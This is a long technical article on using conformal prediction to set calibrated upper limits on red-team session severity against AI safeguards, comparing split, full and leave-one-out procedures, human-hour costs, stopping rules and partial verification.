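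The network must give the same predictions when the labelled examples are rearranged. It meets this requirement through its attention mask, which controls which parts of the input can influence each other. The labelled examples can all influence one another, while each case awaiting a prediction draws only on the examples and itself.

Deng and colleagues also changed the training objective. Earlier in-context networks learned to predict labels accurately, which doesn't necessarily produce small prediction sets. The new objective counts the labels in each set and penalises sets that omit the true label. A plain count changes in jumps, which gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

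With 19 labelled examples and no ties, full and split conformal prediction both have exactly 90% coverage, so they differ only in how efficiently they use the labels. Full conformal prediction uses all 19 and has coverage of 18/20. Split conformal prediction uses ten for fitting and nine for calibration, the minimum at the 90% level, and has coverage of 9/10.

The main test was a simulated radio problem in which a receiver must identify which of four symbols a transmitter sent from a noisy signal. Each task had its own signal distortions. The network trained on 256 tasks and was tested on 512 new ones, with 50 sets of 19 examples per task and ten new signals per set, or 256,000 predictions in all.

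Every method had coverage of around 90%, and full conformal prediction gave smaller sets than the split version. The new network's sets contained 1.216 labels on average, 6.99% fewer than those of the earlier in-context method with ordinary training, whose average works out at about 1.307. Both methods use all 19 examples, so the 7% reduction measures the benefit of the training objective, not of avoiding a split.

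The average times per new signal, on one graphics card, were:

| Method | Split | Full conformal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model trained across all tasks | 0.8 ms | – |
| Network retrained for each task | 15.5–15.6 ms | 59.2–60.3 ms |
| In-context transformer | 2.7–2.8 ms | 2.9 ms |

Each range covers both the ordinary and the new training objective. With the transformer, full conformal prediction takes hardly longer than splitting and about a twentieth as long as it does with actual retraining. Saving those 57 milliseconds could decide whether the method is usable in a radio receiver, but it makes no difference to a red team. A red team has reason to use the transformer only if it predicts better than a simple model from the same few labels.

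A second test used small photographs from 100 categories. Each task was to tell two randomly chosen categories apart, and the test categories were not used in training. Again with 19 examples, the new network's prediction sets averaged 1.091 labels, 5.73% fewer than the earlier in-context method's.

Average set size can be misleading when there are two possible labels, because a set can contain both or neither. An average of 1.091 could mean that 9.1% of the sets contain both labels and none are empty, or that 14.1% contain both and 5% are empty. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, found an extreme case in breast cancer data, where almost 19% of one conformal method's sets were empty and none contained both labels. An empty set is always wrong, so a small average can hide useless predictions. A red team forecasting whether safeguards will fail should look at how often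 a set contains a single label, and how often that label is correct.

With 19 labels, realised coverage can also be low by chance. Even for a predictor fixed in advance, a calibration set of 19 has an 8% chance of giving realised coverage below 80%, compared with 13% for a set of nine. The 8% is only a rough guide for a transformer that takes its examples as context, because such a predictor is not fixed in advance.

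### Two related in-context studies

Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) introduced the earlier method in *From predictions to confidence intervals*. They tested a simplified transformer on artificial linear regression problems, where full conformal prediction with ridge regression is an almost ideal benchmark. For each setting they ran 1,000 trials, each with fresh examples and 100 test cases. The transformer's coverage closely followed that of ridge regression and approached 90% as the number of examples grew. Split conformal prediction varied more from trial to trial, especially with few examples.

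Coverage approaches 90% as the number of examples grows, partly because their rule rounds the highest permitted rank down, while the standard rule rounds it up. Expected coverage under their rule is 45/51, or 88.2%, with 50 examples and 270/301, or 89.7%, with 300.

The transformer saved little time here, because ridge regression is already fast. With 50 examples, the median times were 0.31 seconds for the transformer, 0.41 for full conformal ridge regression and 0.40 for the split version. With 300 examples, they were 0.38, 0.42 and 0.43. This supports using the simplest adequate predictor, since a transformer can at best match a linear model when the linear model describes the data well.

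Full conformal prediction becomes awkward when there are many possible outcomes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Beam Selection for Embodied AI via In-Context Learning and Conformal Prediction*, considered a transmitter that must choose one of 128 directional beams for a moving device, given the device's imprecise location. Each simulated site again supplied 19 labelled examples. Full conformal prediction would have to try all 128 candidate labels for every new location, so they instead left out each example in turn and gave the transformer the other 18. Each beam's score at the new location is the lowest it receives from the 19 resulting predictors. This is the idea behind the jackknife-minmax, and it keeps the full 90% guarantee.

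At the 90% target, the leave-one-out sets were 11.42% smaller than the split sets and only 1.20% larger than the full conformal sets, so the full conformal sets were about 12.5% smaller than the split sets. This is the clearest measure in these studies of what a team gains by using all 19 labels for both fitting and calibration. Computing the sets for ten new locations took 5.84 milliseconds with the leave-one-out version and 69.65 milliseconds with full conformal prediction.

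How much time the jackknife saves over full conformal prediction depends on the number of candidate outcomes. With a yes-or-no outcome, full conformal prediction needs only two versions of the dataset for each new case, one for each possible answer, so leaving out each of the 19 examples in turn would save time only if there were many new cases to predict.

### Prompts, perfect fits and borrowed experience

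Pasting the session records into an ordinary language model, instead of using the special network, would break the symmetry that the proof relies on. Such models process text from left to right under a causal mask, so each example can draw on those before it but not on those after it, and reordering the examples can change the prediction. Huang and colleagues left out the causal mask for this reason, and name models that process text in order as a subject for future work.

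The team can avoid this problem by shuffling all 41 rows, including the new one, and using the same shuffled list to score every row. No session then has a systematically special position, so the scores are exchangeable once the randomness of the shuffle is taken into account. This restores the guarantee, though one unlucky order may still give a poor range. Always placing the new scenario at the end of the prompt would give it a special position again.

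A predictor that fits every row exactly causes a different failure. Suppose the team fits a linear model with at least as many coefficients as rows, so it can reproduce all 41 outcomes. Every score is then zero whatever candidate the team tries, so the new row ties with all the others and the procedure keeps the candidate. The resulting range is the whole severity scale, or unbounded if the scale has no limits, so it always contains the true severity but tells the team nothing about it.

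In-context networks face the same risk, because each labelled example appears both in the context and as a case to predict. A network that copied the label from the context would give every candidate a perfect score. The objective in the 2025 radio study discourages copying, because it would produce sets containing every label.

Another solution is to score each row with a predictor fitted to the other 40. This preserves the symmetry and the 90% guarantee, but with 101 candidates it takes 4,040 fits per new scenario, plus one fit that can be reused for every scenario. For ridge regression, a leverage formula like the one for least squares avoids the extra fits.

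The largest obstacle for a red team is the transformer's prior training, because small prediction sets depend on new tasks resembling the training tasks. In the radio and beam studies, the same simulator produced both. Coverage doesn't depend on this training, because the guarantee holds for any predictor that ignores the order of its examples. When Huang and colleagues changed the range of the inputs and the strength of their effects after training, coverage held, but the transformer's results moved away from those of ridge regression.

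The radio network trained on 256 tasks with 50 sets of 20 labelled cases each, or 256,000 labels. Those labels were simulated and took no human time, but collecting as many from red-team sessions at six hours each would take more than 1.5 million hours. Saved records from earlier systems could supply some training tasks, but no team is likely to have nearly that many.

A ready-made network may be more practical. TabPFN is a transformer for tables, pretrained on a vast number of synthetic datasets, so a team could give it the 41 rows without training a network itself. According to *Tabular foundation model for GEOAI benchmark problems BM/AirportSoilProperties/2/2025* (2025), which applies the model to soil measurements, TabPFN's predictions do not depend on the order of the rows.

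None of these experiments used red-team data, so they don't show whether such a network would beat a straight line on 40 severity ratings. A team can build the choice between them into the conformal procedure. For each candidate severity, the procedure adds up each predictor's left-out errors on all 41 rows and uses the predictor with the smaller total. This comparison includes the new row and ignores row order, so it is part of the fit and the 90% guarantee still holds. Choosing a predictor from the 40 recorded sessions alone would break the symmetry between those sessions and the new one, which the guarantee depends on.

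## When every refit is a new system to attack: a worked cost comparison

When the refitted model is a safeguard rather than a small predictor, the recorded severities may no longer apply. A procedure that refits the safeguard 40 times may therefore need 40 new red-team sessions.

### A safeguard tuned on forty transcripts

In this invented case, a team has transcripts of 40 six-hour sessions against an existing system. The developer uses all 40 to tune a safeguard, a classifier that blocks harmful requests and answers. Before release, the team wants an upper limit on severity that has a 90% chance of holding for a session on a new scenario.

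S is the safeguard tuned on all 40 transcripts, and S₋ᵢ is the one tuned without transcript i. Yᵢ(V) is the severity that a session on scenario i reaches against version V. Session 7 reached 42 against the old system, but nobody knows Y₇(S) or Y₇(S₋₇) until someone attacks those versions. This example uses the severity itself as the score to keep the arithmetic simple, so the limit is the k-th smallest severity in the calibration sessions.

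The team could save time by replaying the attacker's old messages against the new version. That works for single prompts, but in a conversation the reply affects what the person writes next. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing software that picks a language model for each request, therefore has two tracks, one with recorded conversations and one in which a simulated user reacts to each reply. *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, tested replay by sending one model the user messages from a conversation with another. The pass-or-fail verdicts shifted towards those of the model that had produced the original conversation. In red-teaming, an attacker who meets a new refusal will try something else, which the old transcript doesn't contain.

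### Human hours for each procedure

With split conformal prediction, the developer tunes the safeguard on all 40 transcripts and freezes it. The team then runs fresh sessions against the frozen version. A finite 90% limit requires at least nine sessions, which take 54 hours. With nine sessions, the limit is the highest severity among them.

These sessions need new scenarios because the developer has already tuned the safeguard on the old ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack a red team finds into an automated test for later releases. Such tests show whether old weaknesses stay fixed, but they can't calibrate a limit for new scenarios.

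Leaving one out requires 40 versions, each tuned without one transcript. Someone attacks each version on the scenario whose transcript was left out, which takes 40 sessions, or 240 hours. Ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten versions, each tuned without four of the transcripts. This saves 30 rounds of tuning but no red-team hours, because someone still has to attack all 40 scenarios.

Full conformal prediction takes by far the most red-team hours. Suppose the team has attacked 40 scenarios and records only whether the safeguard held or failed. For each possible outcome of a new scenario, the developer adds an invented transcript with that outcome to the data and tunes a version on all 41. The team then attacks the 40 old scenarios again to score them under that version. The two outcomes together take 80 sessions, or 480 hours, for a single new scenario that the team could attack directly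 in six hours. If the team recorded severity in whole numbers from 0 to 100 instead, the same procedure would take 4,040 sessions, or 24,240 hours.

| Procedure | Versions tuned | New sessions | New human hours | Version attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split, minimum | 1 | 9 | 54 | The one for release |
| Split, 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage | 1 | 29 | 174 | The one for release |
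| Ten-fold | 10, plus the one for release | 40 | 240 | Ten tuned on 36 transcripts |
| Leave-one-out | 40, plus the one for release | 40 | 240 | Forty tuned on 39 transcripts |
| Full conformal, two outcomes | 2 per new scenario, plus the one for release | 80 per new scenario | 480 per new scenario | Two tuned on 41 transcripts |

Fitting a model is usually counted as more work than evaluating it on a case, but here evaluation takes more. For full conformal prediction, Barber and colleagues count one evaluation for every combination of new case, candidate outcome and recorded case. With one new case, two candidate outcomes and 40 recorded cases, that gives 1 × 2 × 40 = 80 evaluations. Each evaluation of a safeguard takes a session, so full conformal prediction would take 80 sessions.

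### Which system each bound describes

The split limit applies to S, the version users will get. It is valid however the developer tuned S, as long as the tuning ended before the fresh sessions began and those sessions are exchangeable with later ones.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use the same order of work, fixing the final predictor before they collect calibration data. They study predictors whose deployment changes the data, such as a lending rule that affects who gets credit and therefore who defaults. In an experiment based on real credit records, they simulated applicants who change their details in response to the model. Limits calibrated on historical data, which are comparable to the 40 old transcripts, had coverage well below the 90% target as this manipulation grew stronger. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept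 coverage close to 90%, with wider intervals.

After tuning, the team can still use the old transcripts to fit a predictor of severity, because the split guarantee holds for any predictor chosen before calibration. It can also refit such a predictor on the fresh sessions, using full conformal prediction or the jackknife+, without running more sessions, because only refits of the safeguard itself need new attacks.

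Leave-one-out sessions measure the tuning method. Each of the 40 severities is measured on one scenario, against a safeguard tuned without that scenario. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the average severity across safeguards tuned on all the sets of 39 transcripts the team might have collected. A developer who tunes a separate safeguard for each of many customers might want that number. A team releasing one safeguard would learn more by using the same 240 hours for 40 sessions against that safeguard.

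With two folds of 20, each version would receive 20 sessions, enough to compute a split limit for it. The team could release one version, but the developer would have tuned it on only half of the transcripts, and half of the new sessions would have tested a version that nobody uses.

Full conformal prediction fails to describe S for another reason. Its proof depends on the fit that includes the new scenario's true data, so the guarantee would apply to a safeguard already tuned on that scenario. The developer tuned S without that data, so S may well do worse on the new scenario.

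### Where the jackknife+ proof breaks

The worst-case guarantee of the jackknife+ doesn't carry over to this case. In the tournament that Barber and colleagues use to prove it, the error of session i in its game against session j is

Rᵢⱼ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢⱼ(Xᵢ)|.

The prediction f₋ᵢⱼ(Xᵢ) comes from the model fitted without sessions i and j, so it can change with j, while the outcome Yᵢ stays the same. For a tuned safeguard, the outcome would have to be Yᵢ(S₋ᵢⱼ), the severity reached against the version tuned without transcripts i and j, which can also change with j.

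The counting part of the argument still holds, so the new scenario wins 37 of its 40 games with probability at most 17.1%. But the last step fails, because a miss on the released safeguard no longer implies that the new scenario won those games.

Suppose the leave-one-out sessions give a limit of 50, and a session on the new scenario reaches 60 against S, so the limit misses. The new scenario's game against session 7 compares their results on S₋₇, where the new scenario might reach only 20 and session 7 might reach 45. If the other games go the same way, the new scenario loses all 40 even though the limit missed. Attacking the new scenario on all 40 versions would settle the games, but it would take another 240 hours and none of them would be spent testing S.

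The jackknife+ keeps its guarantee even when the predictor is unstable, because it compares errors from the same fitted model. The team can't make that comparison here, because it needs to know about S but has attacked only the versions that leave a transcript out.

Sharp thresholds can make real tuning unstable. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that the security company Sangfor updates in production. After each round of training, a rule checks the new version's F1 score, which penalises both missed threats and wrongly blocked requests. The version can be released if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and its score on each earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. A score from 90 to just below 95 on the new threat leads to a second stage of training, which in one round raised the score from 93.46 to 98.44.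 If removing one example lowers the score from just above 95 to just below, the versions with and without that example go through different training.

### Removing one example from a prompt

A prompt that contains worked examples raises the same problem but takes much less reviewer time. Suppose a chatbot's prompt includes 40 past requests with good answers, and a reviewer needs a minute to grade each new answer as acceptable or not. To leave out example 7, the team deletes it, sends request 7 to the chatbot and has the reviewer grade the result. Doing this for all 40 examples takes 40 minutes. Full conformal prediction takes 80 minutes for each new request. Grading the answers to nine fresh requests sent with the complete prompt takes nine minutes.

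Even if grading takes little effort, the 40 graded answers come from 40 prompts with 39 examples each, while the product will use the prompt with all 40. Whether one example makes a difference has to be tested. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice and order of examples strongly affected a model's output.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) measured how the effect changes as a prompt grows by giving the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B the same three-digit addition problem after varying numbers of solved examples. When every example used a multiplication sign but gave the sum as its answer, the probabilities of the correct digits at first changed a lot with each added example, then stabilized. When the wrong sign varied between examples, the probabilities kept jumping even with many examples. Forty examples of different attacks are probably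 closer to the varied condition, although results from arithmetic are weak evidence about safeguards.

If the prompt instead asks a model to predict grades that people have already given to saved answers, removing an example changes the prediction but not the grade, so the reviewer has nothing new to grade. This is an ordinary refit of a predictor, and the jackknife+ theorem applies if example order is handled symmetrically.

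### Patching the system halfway through

Suppose a team plans 40 sessions and the developer patches the safeguard after the twentieth, turning version A into version B. The remaining 20 sessions test B, and their second-highest severity gives a 90% limit for B. If the patch had come after session 35, only five sessions would have tested B, and the team would need at least four more to set a 90% limit, which would take at least 24 hours.

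Pooling all 40 sessions gives a limit for an even mixture of A and B, but nobody will use that mixture. If 5% of sessions against A and 15% of sessions against B exceed the limit, its coverage is 90% for the mixture and 85% for B.

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a limit on how much a change of version can reduce coverage. If the team calibrates on A and releases B, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between the two versions' data. This distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between A and B. If it is 0.15, a 90% limit still has at least 75% coverage. But estimating the distance requires sessions against B, and nine of those would be enough to calibrate a limit for B directly.

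If a patch only lowers severities, an upper limit still holds but becomes too cautious. The team can't assume that a patch will only lower them. For example, Sangfor's second update targeted misinformation about territorial sovereignty and raised the F1 score on that threat from 24.62 to 98.98, but the score on LogicBreak, a set of attacks that disguise requests as mathematical symbols, fell from 78.20 to 70.80. Ming and colleagues used fixed test sets, so these figures don't account for attackers who adapt to the update.

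Updates can also arrive faster than a team can calibrate. Each Sangfor update took 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while nine calibration sessions take one team 54 working hours. The system dealt with 14 new threats in two months. If each threat had led to a separate release with its own nine-session limit, calibrating those limits would have taken 756 working hours.

Development can continue while a frozen version is tested. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes safeguards whose released settings are a snapshot, so later edits to the source don't affect them. Developers work on a clone, which goes through its own evaluation and review before release. A red team can finish its sessions against the snapshot while the developer prepares a patch. A dangerous weakness may justify patching immediately, but the patched system then needs a new calibration set. *Institutional Red-Teaming*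 (2026) proposes certifying groups of AI agents and requiring recertification after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rules.

Patching in response to bad sessions can also make the reported limit too low. Suppose the team patches whenever a session exceeds severity 50, restarts its count, and stops after nine sessions in a row at or below 50. The highest of those nine can't exceed 50, however weak the safeguard is. If 20% of sessions exceed 50 and the patches achieve nothing, the team will still get nine such sessions in a row after about 32 sessions on average. It would then report a 90% limit of 50 or less for a system that stays within 50 only 80% of the time. The team can avoid this by choosing the final version first, then running a planned number of sessions and reporting the resulting limit even if it is disappointing.

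### When leaving one out could pay

Leave-one-out is most likely to be worthwhile when the prompts are saved and don't adapt to the system's replies, grading takes a lot of expert time, and tuning barely changes the system's behaviour. Suppose an expert needs an hour to grade each answer. The team already has 40 graded answers from the old system and reruns each prompt on the version tuned without that example. If 34 answers are word for word the same as before, their old grades still apply, and the expert grades only the other six. The team gets 40 leave-one-out results from six hours of grading. Grading six fresh answers from the released version would take just as long, but six results are too few for a finite 90% limit.

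The grades have to be for answers that the tuned versions produce. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that judging a fixed set of responses can't, in general, identify the risk from a model's own responses. Regrading all 40 old answers under a new policy would therefore describe the old system, however careful the expert was.

To apply the 40 results to S, the team also needs stability, meaning that one transcript more or less rarely changes the severity on a new prompt. The argument that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for the jackknife under such a condition adapts to this case:

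1. Imagine adding the new prompt's transcript to the tuning data of each of the 40 leave-one-out versions. Every version then has 40 transcripts, like S.
2. The severities on the 40 left-out prompts under these imagined versions are exchangeable with the new prompt's severity under S. The new one exceeds the second highest of the 40 with probability at most 2/41, or 4.9%.
3. Let ν be the chance that adding the transcript changes the severity on a left-out prompt. The highest severity that the team measured can be below the second highest imagined one only if at least two of the 40 have changed. The expected number of changes is at most 40ν, so the chance of two or more is at most 20ν.
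4. If the team sets its limit at the highest measured severity, the chance of a miss is therefore at most 4.9% + 20ν.

For 90% coverage, ν can be at most 0.26%, or about one prompt in 390. The team can check this without the expert. It runs fresh prompts on both S and a randomly chosen leave-one-out version, using the same random seed, and compares the answers automatically. If 1,169 prompts produce no differences, the team can be 95% confident that ν is below 0.26% for its own 40 transcripts.

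The proof requires the rate averaged over all the sets of transcripts the team might have collected, which is harder to establish. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) describes a test that fits a model with and without one case on many independent datasets and counts the large changes. Here the test would need 1,169 separate sets of 40 transcripts, or 46,760 transcripts in all.

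Reusing the same 40 transcripts doesn't avoid this requirement. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, prove a limit for any test that makes no assumptions about the data or the fitting method. If such a test wrongly certifies an unstable method at most 5% of the time, and its budget covers S and the 40 leave-one-out versions, it will certify even a perfectly stable method at most 5.5% of the time. The team would have to assume that its 40 transcripts are typical, or know from the design of the tuning method that no single transcript has much influence.

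For live sessions, even the check on a single set of transcripts is impractical, because it would take 1,169 pairs of sessions, or 14,028 hours. A computer could not compare the pairs word for word, because attackers make different choices, and two sessions on the same scenario can end differently even against an unchanged safeguard. By contrast, a direct 90% limit on the released version takes 54 hours.

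## Getting the same threshold from fewer human checks: partial verification

The split threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score. The other scores matter only by being above or below it, so a team can sometimes leave a few of them unmeasured and still know the threshold exactly. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible for labels that each take a person several small checks.

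In their setting, each calibration item comes with a ranked list of candidates, such as search-engine passages for a question. A reviewer reads down the list until they find an acceptable candidate, and its rank is the item's score. Mouzouni uses the same kind of score for repeated answers. For a new item, the procedure returns the first q candidates, where q is the threshold. If every new list contains an acceptable candidate, the returned set includes one with probability at least 1 − α. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues had already studied candidate sets with this type of guarantee in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2021).

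### Bounds on an unfinished search

Partway through the work, the reviewer knows two bounds on the score of item i:

- The lower bound Lᵢ is the first rank that the reviewer has not rejected.
- The upper bound Uᵢ is the first rank that the reviewer has accepted, or infinity if there is none yet.

If the reviewer has rejected the whole list, both bounds are infinite. Let L₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest of the n lower bounds and U₍ₖ₎ the k-th smallest of the upper bounds. The threshold q always satisfies

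L₍ₖ₎ ≤ q ≤ U₍ₖ₎,

and the reviewer can stop once the two ends are equal. Yu and colleagues call a set of verdicts that achieves this a calibration certificate.

This condition is also necessary. If every unchecked candidate were acceptable, each score would equal its lower bound and the threshold would be L₍ₖ₎. If every unchecked candidate were unacceptable, the threshold would be U₍ₖ₎. Both possibilities fit the verdicts so far, so the reviewer can't know the threshold while L₍ₖ₎ and U₍ₖ₎ differ.

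### Checking rank by rank

The stopping condition leaves open which candidate to check next. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues propose, called rank-layer calibration, the reviewer works across the lists instead of finishing them one at a time:

1. Check the first candidate in every list.
2. Check the second candidate in every list that has no accepted candidate yet.
3. Continue with the third rank, the fourth and so on.
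4. After each check, recompute L₍ₖ₎ and U₍ₖ₎, and stop as soon as they are equal.

Their example has five lists and k = 4, so the coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Finishing the first list takes ten checks. The table shows the bounds after each rank.

| List | Checks to finish | Bounds after rank 1 | Bounds after rank 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 to ∞ | 3 to ∞ |
| B | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 to ∞ | 2 to 2 |
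| D | 2 | 2 to ∞ | 2 to 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 to ∞ | 2 to 2 |
| Fourth smallest | – | 2 to ∞ | 2 to 2 |

The reviewer makes five checks at rank 1 and four at rank 2, then stops after nine in total. The threshold is 2 whether list A has an acceptable candidate at rank 3, at rank 10 or nowhere. Complete verification gives the same threshold but takes 17 checks. Someone who knew the verdicts in advance could prove the result with seven checks, by finishing lists B to E and skipping A.

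The order of the checks matters as much as the stopping condition. A reviewer who uses the same stopping condition but finishes one list at a time needs seven checks if list A comes last and 17 otherwise. With rank-layer calibration, the reviewer never needs more than nine here, because they make at most two checks on the long list.

### Less than twice the minimum

Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the waste. Let W be the fewest checks that could prove the threshold with hindsight, T the number that rank-layer calibration uses, and m = n − k + 1. Then

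W ≤ T ≤ (2 − 1/m)W.

The theorem assumes that the threshold is finite, every check takes equal effort, candidates are checked in rank order, and k ≥ m. Any coverage target of at least 50% satisfies the last condition. With 40 lists and a 90% target, m is 4 and the factor is 1.75. No deterministic procedure that checks each list in order can guarantee a smaller factor.

The proof compares the wasted checks with the necessary ones. A certificate needs an accepted candidate within the first q ranks of k lists, and it needs rejections of everything before rank q in m lists. Since k + m = n + 1, the two groups share t ≥ 1 lists, and t − 1 lists are in neither group. The certificate requires q checks on each shared list, while rank-layer calibration wastes at most q checks on each list in neither group. It can also waste one check on each list that the certificate uses only for rejections, but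 for q ≥ 2 the certificate includes at least one check on each of those lists. The waste is therefore smaller than W. If q = 1, the certificate takes k checks and the procedure takes at most n, which is less than 2k when k ≥ m.

### What the experiments saved

Yu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task, using stored verdicts instead of new human reviews. For retrieval, they used 97 search queries with passages that assessors had graded for relevance. For mathematics, two small Llama models had each written 256 answers to each of 500 problems, a reward model ranked the answers, and a program compared them with the reference solution. For configuration evaluation, each of 244 datasets had 890 to 1,530 candidate setups for a machine-learning model, and a setup was acceptable if its error was close enough to that of the best setup.

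The table gives the average number of checks over 10,000 random draws of the calibration items. The saving comes from using rank-layer calibration instead of finishing one list at a time, with the same stopping condition for both.

| Task | Items | Coverage target | Complete | One list at a time | Rank by rank | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 40 | 80% | 265 | 261 | 174 | 33% |
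| Mathematics, 1B model | 300 | 80% | 10,961 | 10,925 | 2,878 | 74% |
| Mathematics, 3B model | 300 | 80% | 8,420 | 8,385 | 1,523 | 82% |
| Configurations, random ranking | 100 | 90% | 125 | 119 | 101 | 15% |
| Configurations, learned ranking | 100 | 90% | 244 | 226 | 93 | 59% |

All three methods gave identical thresholds in every draw. On average, rank-layer calibration used only 2–7% more checks than the hindsight minimum, far below the theorem's limit. At a minute per check, it would save a reviewer 87 minutes on the retrieval task and 134 hours on the mathematics task with the smaller model.

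### When the savings are large

When rank-layer calibration stops at a finite threshold, exactly k lists have an accepted candidate. The other n − k can stay unfinished, so the saving depends on how long those searches would have been. On the mathematics task, 59 of the 300 lists can stay unfinished. The smaller model had no correct answer for 9.6% of the problems, and rejecting all 256 answers to about 29 such problems accounts for roughly two thirds of the checks in complete verification.

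A better ranking can increase the saving even when it makes some searches longer. For the configuration task, Yu and colleagues learned a ranking from other datasets. It put an acceptable setup first for most datasets but far down the list for a few, so complete verification took almost twice as many checks as with a random ranking. Rank-layer calibration took fewer because it didn't have to finish the long searches. However, learning the ranking took about 151,000 checks, so the method is worthwhile only if the ranking already exists or will be used many times.

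Higher coverage leaves fewer lists unfinished and usually requires deeper searches in the rest. At 90% coverage, the saving fell to 20% for retrieval, 12% for mathematics with the smaller model and 40% with the larger one. With nine items and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score and n − k is zero. A finite threshold requires an accepted candidate in every list, so partial verification saves no checks. The same is true with the 29 items that give 95% confidence of 90% coverage.

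When the threshold is infinite, rank-layer calibration can take more checks than finishing one list at a time. To prove that the threshold is infinite, the reviewer has to reject every candidate in m lists, and working rank by rank spreads the checks over all the lists before finishing any. In a test with only the first 32 answers per problem, the threshold was always infinite, and rank-layer calibration took 3,434 checks on average, compared with 2,425 for one list at a time.

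The method can also make a larger calibration set practical. With the larger mathematics model and an 80% target, partial verification of 300 problems took 1,536 checks, while complete verification of 75 took 2,130. The larger set reduced the average number of answers returned from 23.1 to 17.2 and made that number much less variable. Partial verification of the 75 problems would have taken only 490 checks, so this improvement still required about a thousand more.

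### Why this stopping rule needs no correction

Deciding when to stop based on the results so far usually biases the results. Partial verification avoids this because the team chooses the n items beforehand and the final threshold is exactly the one that complete verification would give. The order of the checks affects only the reviewer's workload.

The guarantee still holds if the reviewer runs out of time, because the upper bound U₍ₖ₎ is never below the true threshold, so returning the first U₍ₖ₎ candidates covers at least as often as using the true threshold. But with rank-layer calibration, U₍ₖ₎ stays infinite until the last check, so a team that expects to run out of time may prefer to finish lists one by one. Any 37 finished lists out of 40, each with an accepted candidate, give a finite 90% threshold, though it is often conservative.

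Another kind of stopping rule decides how much evidence to collect for each item before scoring it. Mouzouni proves that a system may answer some questions five times and others twenty without breaking exchangeability, as long as calibration and new questions follow the same rule and the rule doesn't use the correct answer. Sampling every calibration question ten times and then stopping early on new ones would break it. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026), which classifies defects on silicon wafers, notes that samples can stop at different times under one common rule, but that using the calibrated thresholds to change that rule removes the exact guarantee.

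### Stopping when the bound looks good

Deciding whether to run another session is riskier, because the number of calibration sessions the team runs then depends on the results. Suppose 10% of sessions against a system would exceed severity 50, so 50 is the correct 90% limit. The team runs nine sessions. If none exceeds 50, it stops and reports the highest severity. Otherwise, it runs ten more and reports the second-highest severity of all 19.

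If the team fixes either sample size in advance, coverage averages exactly 90%. Under this plan, the team stops after nine sessions 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and the limit then covers only 81% of future sessions on average. Coverage averages 92.5% in the other cases and 88% overall. The proof fails because the decision to stop depends on the first nine sessions being mild but not on the next session, which may not be mild.

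Checking results more often makes a misleading one more likely. If 20% of sessions exceed 50, a team that plans 40 sessions has about a 3% chance of ending with a 90% limit of 50 or less. If the team checks after every session from the ninth to the fortieth and stops at the first such limit, the chance is 18%.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) deals with this problem in software that searches for the best solution to a planning problem. If the software stops as soon as it predicts that the current solution is good enough, it is in effect running hundreds of tests, any of which could be wrong. The remedy is to calibrate one threshold beforehand on complete runs, using the lowest prediction reached so far. For a red team, a complete run would be an entire series of sessions, so calibrating a stopping rule this way would take many series.

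Splitting the permitted miss rate between the looks takes fewer red-team hours. A team that wants two looks can ask for 95% coverage at each, which keeps the total chance of a miss to at most 10%. The first look then needs at least 19 sessions (114 hours) instead of nine sessions.

### Stopping when another label would add little

A team can also stop labelling when more labels would hardly narrow its ranges. *Provably Label-Efficient Conformal Prediction*, presented at ICML in 2026, develops such a rule for calibration labels. The rule estimates how much each additional label would improve future predictions and weighs this against the labelling effort, while preserving the conformal guarantee. Under certain conditions, a team using it does almost as well as one that knew from the start how many labels to collect. In experiments on image classification and text labelling, the rule saved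 many labels and the predictions remained reliable.

The benefit can shrink quickly. Suppose, as a constructed example, that the scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten points, so many errors are small and a few are large. The table gives the average 90% threshold at four sample sizes, each with exactly 90% marginal coverage.

| Sessions | Human hours | Average threshold |
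| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 54 | 28.3 points |
| 19 | 114 | 25.5 points |
| 29 | 174 | 24.6 points |
| 39 | 234 | 24.2 points |

The first ten extra sessions lower the threshold by 2.8 points, and the last ten by 0.4. If a team can guess the distribution of its scores from earlier work, it can make this calculation before it begins, fix the number of sessions and use the ordinary guarantee. The adaptive rule is more useful when the team has no basis for that guess.

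A threshold may stop moving before a red team has checked enough cases. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (Qu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that stops labelling when one more case changes a conformal threshold by no more than a set amount. With nine sessions and a 90% target, a tenth session leaves the threshold unchanged nine times out of ten, so a red team using this rule alone would usually stop almost at once. Qu and colleagues designed the rule for estimating the accuracy of a panel of AI judges, where their settings imply at least 56 labelled cases. The rule doesn't provide a coverage guarantee.

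Estimating an average is a simpler goal, and the team can stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) reports an 80% reduction in computation compared with a fixed-size test of vision-language models, when a confidence interval 2.5 points wide was allowed. A red team could use such a method to estimate the share of saved prompts that succeed, but it would not give a range for the next session.

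### Correcting automated labels with human ones

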